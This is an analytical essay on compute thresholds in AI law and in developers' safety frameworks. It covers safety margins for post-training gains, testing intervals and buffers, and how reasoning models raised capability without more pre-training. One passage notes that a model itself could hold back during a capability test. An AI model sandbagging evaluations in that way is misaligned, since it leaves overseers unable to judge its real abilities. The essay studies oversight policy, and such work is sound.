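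Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and setting the threshold too high does nine times as much harm as setting it too low by the same amount, the best choice is the value of G that has a 90 percent chance of being high enough. Heim and Koessler make the related point that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. A registration rule can therefore use a more cautious margin than a rule that requires expensive audits.

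Whether a developer can still withdraw its model matters even more. Take the invented model, with D at 10^27, a tenfold gain every year and a yearly revision. The threshold starts at 10^26, so the law does not cover the model. To become dangerous, it needs a gain of

10^27 / (6×10^25) ≈ 17

which takes about 15 months. After twelve months the regulator revises the threshold. With the techniques then available, models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, so the new threshold is 10^25 and the law covers the invented model three months before it becomes dangerous. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can test it, add safeguards or shut it down.

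If the developer has published the weights, the revision comes too late because nobody can recall the copies, so the margin has to cover all the gains that people will find for as long as they use the model. Tenfold gains each year for three years would make G 1,000 and the threshold 10^24, which would cover models that cost about $700,000 to train. This is probably too pessimistic, since gains on a single model must run out eventually. Still, there is a good case for giving models with published weights a wider margin than others. A closed model is in the same position if someone steals its weights.

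### Enhancements and better pre-training

G covers only enhancements. Developers also find better pre-training algorithms, which let new models reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. These algorithms don't improve the hypothetical model, because it has already finished pre-training.

If a regulator lowers the threshold because algorithms have improved, the lower threshold should apply only to models trained with the better algorithms, since older models with the same compute are no more capable than before. Erben and colleagues mention that rules could exclude older systems by date of development, but warn that this would complicate the law considerably. If the regulator lowers the threshold because of a new post-training enhancement, it should also apply to existing models, because the enhancement works on them too.

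A regulator can mostly deal with better algorithms as they arrive, since the models that will use them do not exist yet. Some margin is still necessary for models trained between revisions. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor A over that period, the threshold for a model trained at the end of it is

T_new = D / (A × G)

With A at 3 and G at 10, the threshold for new models is about 3×10^25 operations, while the threshold for models that already existed at the start stays at 10^26. The law would therefore cover a new model trained with 6×10^25 operations but not the invented model. This is the right outcome because, with the new enhancements, the new model would perform like one trained today with 1.8×10^27 operations, and the invented model like one trained with 6×10^26.

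Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind collaborators make a similar distinction. They doubt that regular updates to the threshold can account for new kinds of post-training, but write that such updates could be enough if only pre-training algorithms were improving.

Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips let more companies afford a given number of operations but do not change what those operations can achieve. The AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for updates may therefore reflect a misunderstanding. D rises if society learns to defend itself against a dangerous ability, so Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold would need to fall.

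| Change | Existing models | New models | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New enhancement | More capable | More capable | Margin in advance, and a lower threshold for all models at the next revision |
| Better pre-training algorithm | No change | More capable | Lower threshold for new models |
| Cheaper chips | No change | More companies can train them | None for safety, perhaps a higher threshold to limit the burden |
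| Better defenses in society | Less dangerous | Less dangerous | Higher threshold |

### A forecast of future gains

In March 2024, Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos attempted the forecast that the formula requires. They were worried about open or stolen models, so they wanted to know how much techniques from later years would improve a model after its release.

They listed 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, many of them from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and estimated each one's gain on a hypothetical average task, which usually meant lowering the published figure. For example, WebGPT, a model that looks up answers with a web browser, had an estimated gain of 20 on factual questions. They decided that such questions made up two fifths of what mattered, so they lowered the gain to 8.

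They did not expect gains to multiply fully, so they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. At 1 the gains multiply in full, and at 0 the weaker technique adds nothing. For the three techniques that give a model tools or text to look things up in, the result was

8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

They then combined the five groups of techniques in order of size, counting the largest in full and giving each further group less weight:

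total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.22 × C₄^0.13

The group totals for October 2023 were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for agent software and 16 for tools. Multiplying them would give about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. In May 2020 the only technique on the list was putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with a gain of 26. The total therefore grew about ninefold a year, close to the tenfold yearly growth in the paper's fitted line.

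The result depends heavily on the constant 0.6, which they chose from intuition and a few spot checks. They also tried other values, and each gives a different threshold when D is 10^27.

| Constant | Gain per year | Revision after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 6×10^25 |
| 0.45 | 6 | 4×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 3×10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
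| 0.8 | 40 | 1.6×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 6×10^23 |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of about 3 if the regulator revises the threshold every six months, and by a factor of 100 if it does so every two years. A regulator who knows little about G can therefore reduce the effect of that uncertainty by revising the threshold often.

Eli and Joel rightly asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. Part of the trend comes from higher spending, because the techniques used more computation over the years. Eli and Joel also missed many techniques and could not measure others, and they guessed that these errors would roughly cancel. One of their few direct checks contradicted their assumption that gains overlap. On a set of questions that require several lookups, two agent methods with gains of about 400-fold and 4-fold had a combined gain of about 1,850-fold, slightly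 more than the product.

Diminishing returns are a bigger problem. Researchers tested the techniques on different and generally stronger models over time, so the trend does not show how far any one model can improve. Eli and Joel think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, whatever techniques were added. Yet a 45,000-fold total gain would mean that GPT-3, with the techniques of late 2023, could match a raw model trained with 1.4×10^28 operations, which is hard to believe.

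The trend also starts from raw models, while G starts from finished products that already include most of these techniques. For both reasons, tenfold a year is probably too high for G. Reasoning models do fit the forecast, though they are only one technique. The first appeared in late 2024, about a year after the last technique on the list, and Epoch AI estimates their gain at about tenfold, which matches a year of the trend.

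### The case against a fixed margin

A safety margin covers models that may never become dangerous. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, a margin that lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models covered. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold below the frontier gives a large "margin of safety" but say it is also the most likely to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

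The numbers behind the margin are also guesses. Nobody has measured D, and the 10^27 in the example is arbitrary. If D and G could each be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27. Using the cautious value for both would be excessive, because the two errors are unlikely to both make the threshold too high. If the errors are independent, lowering the threshold by a factor of about five is as cautious as allowing a factor of three for D or G alone. D and G also differ from one danger to another. A model may need far less compute to help with hacking than with designing a pathogen, and agent software may improve its hacking much more. A single threshold has to be low enough for the danger with the smallest D/G.

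Heim later co-wrote a report with Erben and colleagues that points in the other direction. It recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that the Commission can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, though it notes that its four authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. According to the report, compute thresholds would stop working if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with little additional compute. Lowering the thresholds sharply would then flood regulators with models without reliably identifying the most capable.

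Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, and cited the continued growth of training compute. That growth shows that developers still find it worthwhile to spend more on training, but this could be true even if cheap improvements also add a lot.

Erben and colleagues' method even leads to a margin in the opposite direction. Because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, they say that a threshold reviewed every six months should be set higher, to allow for the largest models doubling in size. For the same six months, the D/G formula with a tenfold yearly gain sets the threshold three times lower. Both calculations are sound, but they differ in purpose, since Erben and colleagues want to find the top models and a safety margin is meant to find dangerous ones.

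One advantage of a safety margin is that it takes effect before a new post-training technique exists. Developers know their duties when they plan a training run, and the regulator does not have to notice a breakthrough and react in time. This advantage is hard to replace for models with published weights. A margin also adds little expense if developers who cross the threshold only have to register and test the model. A threefold to tenfold margin for these duties, with a higher threshold for more expensive ones, seems easier to defend than no margin or a hundredfold one.

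### Revision, designation and testing

The other ways to deal with future gains all involve reacting to them. One is to revise the threshold often. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether it needs updating. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on thresholds for pausing AI development, cites the Commission's power to change the EU threshold by delegated act as a model.

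Frequent revision makes the necessary margin smaller but does not remove it. Training runs take two to six months, so a developer might begin a run under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues also observe that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so an average gain of threefold every six months could consist of almost no gain for a year and then a tenfold gain within weeks.

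A regulator can also keep the threshold unchanged and designate individual models. ESM3, a language model trained on biological sequence data, used 10^24 operations of training compute, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate it because of the types of input and output it handles. A safety margin would cover ESM3 only if it lowered the threshold below 10^24 for every general-purpose model.

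That argument is about what ESM3 was built to do, not later improvements, but the same power would work for a model that a new technique had made dangerous. Erben and colleagues rely on this power as the backstop for their higher threshold. It is much more precise than a safety margin, but it works only if the Commission learns of the improvement.

Repeated testing would uncover such improvements without converting them into compute. Heim and Koessler recommend testing models with fine-tuning and other enhancements already applied. They would repeat the tests periodically, and again when an enhanced version amounts to a new family of models, but not for every small change. The threshold would still be needed to select which models to test. Tests are also better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a developer or even the model itself could hold back during the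 test.

A test also cannot include a technique that nobody has invented yet. METR therefore recommends building a safety margin into the tests, to allow for improvements that a developer makes before the next round and for what outsiders might achieve with stolen weights.

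## Margins in AI developers' own safety frameworks

Three AI developers built margins of this kind into their testing rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules are part of voluntary documents, usually called safety frameworks, that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a company will have ready before a model acquires them. A model can gain an ability between two tests, so the first frameworks set how often the company would test. Two of them also set how far below the danger level a test should give a warning. All three developers have since removed these numbers from their frameworks.

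### The first versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted models into safety levels. One sign that a model had reached the third level was a 50 percent success rate on tasks required to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic planned to test for the next safety level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning and the dangerous level. It made this buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue during the tests, which can take a long time.

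OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" occurred. The framework gave no numerical buffer and did not define effective compute.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out a plan to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company wanted its tests to give a warning before a model came within one such interval of a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards. The article *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the testing interval was an aim, not a commitment.

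| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute before a new test | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times |
| Trigger for other improvements | 3 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Buffer below the danger level | 6 times | No figure | 6 times or 3 months |

Google DeepMind's safety buffer was only as large as the interval between its tests. A model slightly too weak to trigger a warning at one test could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to run the tests or respond. Under Anthropic's figures, the same model would still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

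### What effective compute measured

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. It suggested measuring this through the model's abilities, such as its loss on a set of test texts. A developer could fit a curve of loss against compute for models trained with older methods, then find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's loss. For example, if a model's pre-training took 6×10^25 operations but older methods would have needed 1.8×10^26 to reach the same loss, its effective compute is 1.8×10^26, three times the compute used in pre-training.

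The method needs precise measurements of loss, because on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve a fourfold rise in compute lowers the loss by only about 7 percent. A 1 percent error in the loss therefore changes the estimate of effective compute by about 22 percent.

Google DeepMind used scaling laws to combine model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. It estimated that a sixfold rise in this number meant a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the Chinchilla finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4. The model grows less if better algorithms account for part of the rise.

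Loss does not reliably measure improvements made after pre-training. A search tool or better agent software can make a model much more useful without changing how well it predicts text. Anthropic's definition of effective compute nominally covered better fine-tuning, but loss would not have reflected much of the benefit. A released model has also finished pre-training, so it might never trigger a test based on loss again. Anthropic therefore added the three-month interval to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

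A calendar-based trigger works best if post-training improves steadily. OpenAI's trigger is better suited to sudden gains, but it depends on someone recognizing a breakthrough when it happens. OpenAI illustrated this with an invented case that a rule based only on compute would have missed. In it, OpenAI's staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and estimate that a model still in training will reach the highest level of risk in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards.

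Anthropic's definition of the danger level also allowed for cheap improvements to a model after training. A model belonged to the third level if it was dangerous immediately, or if known post-training techniques could make it so for less than 1 percent of the total training cost. For the invented model, 1 percent is 9×10^23 operations, or about $630,000 at Clark's price. That is enough to remove a model's safeguards or to apply most of the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. It would not cover the model's own reinforcement learning, which took 22 times as many operations.

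This definition included only techniques that Anthropic knew about at the time of the test, so the buffer had to account for any new ones. The company acknowledged that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer because of the pace of post-training research.

### When a model needs another test

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a legal margin, that models become dangerous at 10^27 operations of pre-training with today's techniques. With a sixfold buffer, a developer's tests would show warning signs at about 1.7×10^26 operations. The developer tests the hypothetical model at release and finds no warning signs.

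Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, the next test is due when effective compute reaches 2.4×10^26 or when three months have passed, whichever comes first. Because the model's pre-training is over, the three-month deadline determines when the test is due. If new enhancements bring a tenfold gain each year (Eli and Joel's estimate, which is probably too high), the model's equivalent pre-training compute grows by a factor of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, every three months.

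| Months after the first test | Equivalent pre-training compute | Further gain needed to become dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×10^25 | 17 times | No warning |
| 3 | 1.1×10^26 | 9.4 times | No warning |
| 6 | 1.9×10^26 | 5.3 times | Warning |
| 15 | 1.1×10^27 | None | Dangerous |

The warning comes after six months and leaves the developer almost nine months to prepare safeguards. A developer would have less time if it tested a model just before the model reached the warning level. At this pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about nine months. If the next test is three months later, the developer has about six months left. With a test every six months, it would have about three.

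The buffer is less comfortable when a company is also training a larger successor. The successor's effective compute can rise almost fourfold while almost three months of post-training progress accumulate, and neither change alone requires a test. Together they come to

4 × 1.8 ≈ 7

which is more than the sixfold buffer. The buffer covers both changes only if post-training gains stay below about fivefold a year. The two clocks measured separate kinds of progress, but the buffer had to absorb both.

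After a warning, Anthropic would continue training if the next level's safeguards were ready, and otherwise pause to study the risk. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one. If it learned that a released model was more capable than the tests had shown, it planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

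### Anthropic's six-month interval

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time-based one from three months to six. Under the new rules, a quick preliminary check determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, now measured on automated tests in relevant fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

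According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the interval was lengthened because the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. That was a real drawback, since a weak test can miss the same ability each time it is repeated. But in the worked example, the longer interval halves the minimum warning time.

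The same revision removed the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent rule. Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. A regulator choosing a legal margin knows much less than Anthropic, which can study its own models in detail. But this uncertainty does not make having no number better than having a rough one. Outsiders could not have checked the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew exactly where the danger level was, but they could have argued about whether six was enough.

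Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement that its staff show, for each model that needed full testing, that the model was unlikely to reach a danger level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Widely accessible meant that a group with moderate resources could use the technique without confidential information or large custom infrastructure. The company wanted this margin in case, in the months after testing, a customer improved the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or someone stole the model and improved it.

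The testers also had to assume that an attacker might steal the model. They tested versions without safety training, which could hide an ability, and considered what an attacker could add with fine-tuning, agent software and expert prompts. They made informal forecasts of how much these methods would improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was just below a danger level, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

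This approach was stricter than the old one because Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the danger level if the staff could not make their case, even if no test had shown that it had. At a tenfold gain per year, six months of ordinary progress is a factor of about three, so the headroom should be at least that large. The word "surprising" weakens the requirement, because the case for a model's safety could leave out a sudden breakthrough, which is surprising by definition.

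### The versions in force in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version has no fourfold trigger, six-month trigger or numerical buffer, and it no longer explicitly requires headroom for later post-training gains. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

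The reports preserve part of the old calendar-based schedule, since a released model comes up for review again even if nobody has trained it further. Each report must include test results and other evidence for every model it covers, but the policy does not expressly require new tests of older models, so a report could rely on results from before a new technique appeared.

Anthropic gives no specific reason in the changelog for removing the two triggers. More generally, it writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger level. It also no longer promises to keep risks low regardless of what its competitors do, because a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This concern about competitors explains why a company might weaken a promise to pause, but it has little to do with how often to test.

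Losing the compute trigger probably matters less than losing the headroom. The new policy's example of normal progress is a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, raising effective compute ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month deadline, and usually the six-month one, would have required a test before the compute trigger did.

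Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety buffer" but no longer attaches a number to it. By version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, it had introduced an "alert threshold" that warns when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, places this threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level. Its record of changes does not explain what happened to the sixfold and three-month figures.

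The company now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it typically checks after a post-training run whether abilities have increased materially. It repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This suits post-training better than a fixed schedule, because the check comes just after the model changes, however little compute the change took. But it can miss improvements that don't change the model itself, such as a customer's new agent software. To allow for these, Google DeepMind tries to test its models with suitable software and extra inference compute, which covers techniques it already knows.

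Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes the margin too small. It can also update the threshold after a warning if it concludes the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction. Such corrections are reasonable when a test turns out to be too cautious, but unless a company publishes the size of its margin, outsiders cannot tell whether it has corrected a bad test or accepted a smaller margin.

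Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that these levels mark abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. A model that reaches one already poses a risk of its own, so the levels are not a buffer, though they are easy to confuse with one. The analysis supports the addition but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment.

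OpenAI replaced its testing interval in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires testing when a release or another change could plausibly bring a model to a danger level. This covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major new agents, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. It also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain.

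OpenAI writes that it releases better models more often because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. This is probably why it stopped using doublings of effective compute.

The new framework is also the most explicit of the three about techniques not yet invented. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later achieve with it. The company says it accounts for this uncertainty, watches for new techniques and repeats its assessments as needed, but it does not specify how much to add to a test result or how soon to test again. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below the danger level, fine-tuned and distilled versions of it ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to think they are much more capable.

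In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### A buffer in a model card

Developers usually report their test results in a model card or system card, a document published with a new model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, has summarized the card for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to its summary, Google considers a model to have an acceptable safety buffer if it has not reached the alert threshold for a critical capability level. But ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities.

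Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses more closely how near the model is to the critical level and then makes a response plan. The allowance for later improvement is the remaining distance to that level, which the framework does not quantify. In the worked example, the model could be a factor of 5 below the danger level when the warning comes, or only a factor of 1.2. At a tenfold gain each year, the developer would have about eight months to prepare in the first case and about one month in the second.

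## Reasoning models: large gains from the same pre-training

The first real test of Heim and Koessler's tenfold margin came within months, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They learned to do this after pre-training, probably with few additional operations, and did far better at mathematics and science than OpenAI's earlier models. By April 2025 a successor, o3, had improved again with almost no change in pre-training. The total gain was probably at least as large as the tenfold margin.

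### How checkable problems teach a model to reason

Developers had previously used reinforcement learning mostly to make models helpful and polite, with people's ratings as the score. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, but a computer can quickly check a model's solution to a mathematics problem against a known answer, or a program against a set of tests. Training on scores from checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

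In each round, the model receives a problem and writes several attempts, say 16, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. A program gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = the attempt's score − the average score of all attempts at the problem

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training adjusts the parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

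The model can learn to reason without demonstrations. Attempts that check a result or try a second approach tend to be right more often, so training reinforces those habits along with the answers. Attempts also tend to get longer, because each extra token gives the model more computation and a place to write down intermediate results.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that is already fairly good.

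Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of generated text. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N. The total is about 4×10^12 operations per token for the invented model, so its reinforcement learning budget of 2×10^25 operations is enough for about 5 trillion tokens, or 500 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

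In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in six to ten months. After that, further growth would be as expensive as growth in pre-training, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

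### From GPT-4o to o1

Comparing GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model from May 2024, with o1 at its highest reasoning setting shows the size of the first gain most clearly. Epoch AI and its co-authors report scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of the hardest problems in the MATH test.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |

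On the mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers fell from 50 to 5 percent. The reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead, the scores would hardly have changed, because on the 2020 scaling curve 10 percent more compute lowers loss by only about half a percent.

Some of this is guesswork, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, and Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was developed from GPT-4o. The comparison also combines two changes, since o1 had extra training and wrote much longer answers. Neither change would have achieved much alone, because GPT-4o lacked the training to make good use of so many tokens, and o1 needed long answers to use most of what it had learned.

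### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August. Each whole-numbered GPT generation had previously taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

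Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with these methods matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with older methods.

That does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which cost more on a larger model because every attempt takes more operations. It also requires a large stock of good problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. (A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch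 AI isn't sure how much that mattered.)

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute once failed experiments are included. None of the laws covered so far counts such experiments.

A threshold set between the compute totals of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5. A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run could have the same problem. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its compute. If the largest run had started at GPT-4's size and grown at that rate for those two and a half years, it would have ended up 56 times as large.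 A threshold at a tenth of that would be 5.6 times GPT-4's compute, too high to cover most of the best models.

### Pre-training loss and the capability index

Two sets of company data published in late 2026 allow a more direct comparison. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper.

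To calculate loss, researchers give the model a text it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 80, 50 and 10 percent, its loss (also called log-perplexity) is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.07. The typical probability is e^(−loss), here 34 percent.

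OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of files from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent, up from 37 percent for GPT-3.5. These small differences have accompanied large changes in what models can do.

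The capability index measures test performance instead. Epoch AI created the original, and Anthropic uses its own version. Both rely on item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who took different exams. In a simple form, it assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d the test's difficulty and a how sharply scores rise with ability. Researchers estimate these numbers for all models and tests together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, a model can then receive a score without taking every test.

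The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a companion page of notes. The scores are still close for o1 and o3, the two models that matter most here. Anthropic gives them 142.5 and 149, while Epoch AI gives them 142.7 and 147.1.

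### Equal loss, different ability

The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures from Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
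| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its losses can be compared with each other but not with OpenAI's. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models, released over about eight months, show a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

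Loss describes the pre-trained model, so if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the two would have the same loss by definition. The equal losses therefore support Epoch AI's guess that it did. They also show that a measure of pre-training can reveal little about a finished model.

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, yet it scores 5.5 points below o1 and 12 below o3. Heim and Koessler expected enhancements to improve all models without changing their order much, but reasoning training reversed the order because OpenAI had applied it only to some models. The original ranking might return once every model has had the same training.

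Companies may also have gained from the method at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Kaplan's figures fit this only partly, since Claude gained ten points at constant loss between June 2024 and February 2025, which is already a fast pace. However, three models are too few to establish a trend.

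Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index across the industry has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took eleven months, and at the slower rate it would have taken almost four years. Reasoning training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in a separate analysis Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out.

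### Converting 22 points into compute

Regulators count operations, so it is tempting to convert the gain into equivalent pre-training compute, the measure Davidson and colleagues introduced. The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate. It needs a slope, meaning the number of index points that ordinary models gain from a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 can provide one, because neither had reasoning training. They are 10 points apart. Suppose that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is then

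10^(22/10) ≈ 160

On the same assumption, o1's 15.5-point gain is equivalent to using about 35 times as much compute, and the 10-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet is equivalent to using 10 times as much.

The factor of 160 is very uncertain. OpenAI has not published the compute used for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so the tenfold ratio between them is an assumption. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the o1 and o3 scores are each about three points wide, so the real gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could easily be 8 or 12 points instead of 10. Even if the 22-point gain were exact, these two uncertainties would allow a wide range of factors.

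| Compute of GPT-4.5 relative to GPT-4o | If the models are 12 points apart | 10 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 | 34 | 84 |
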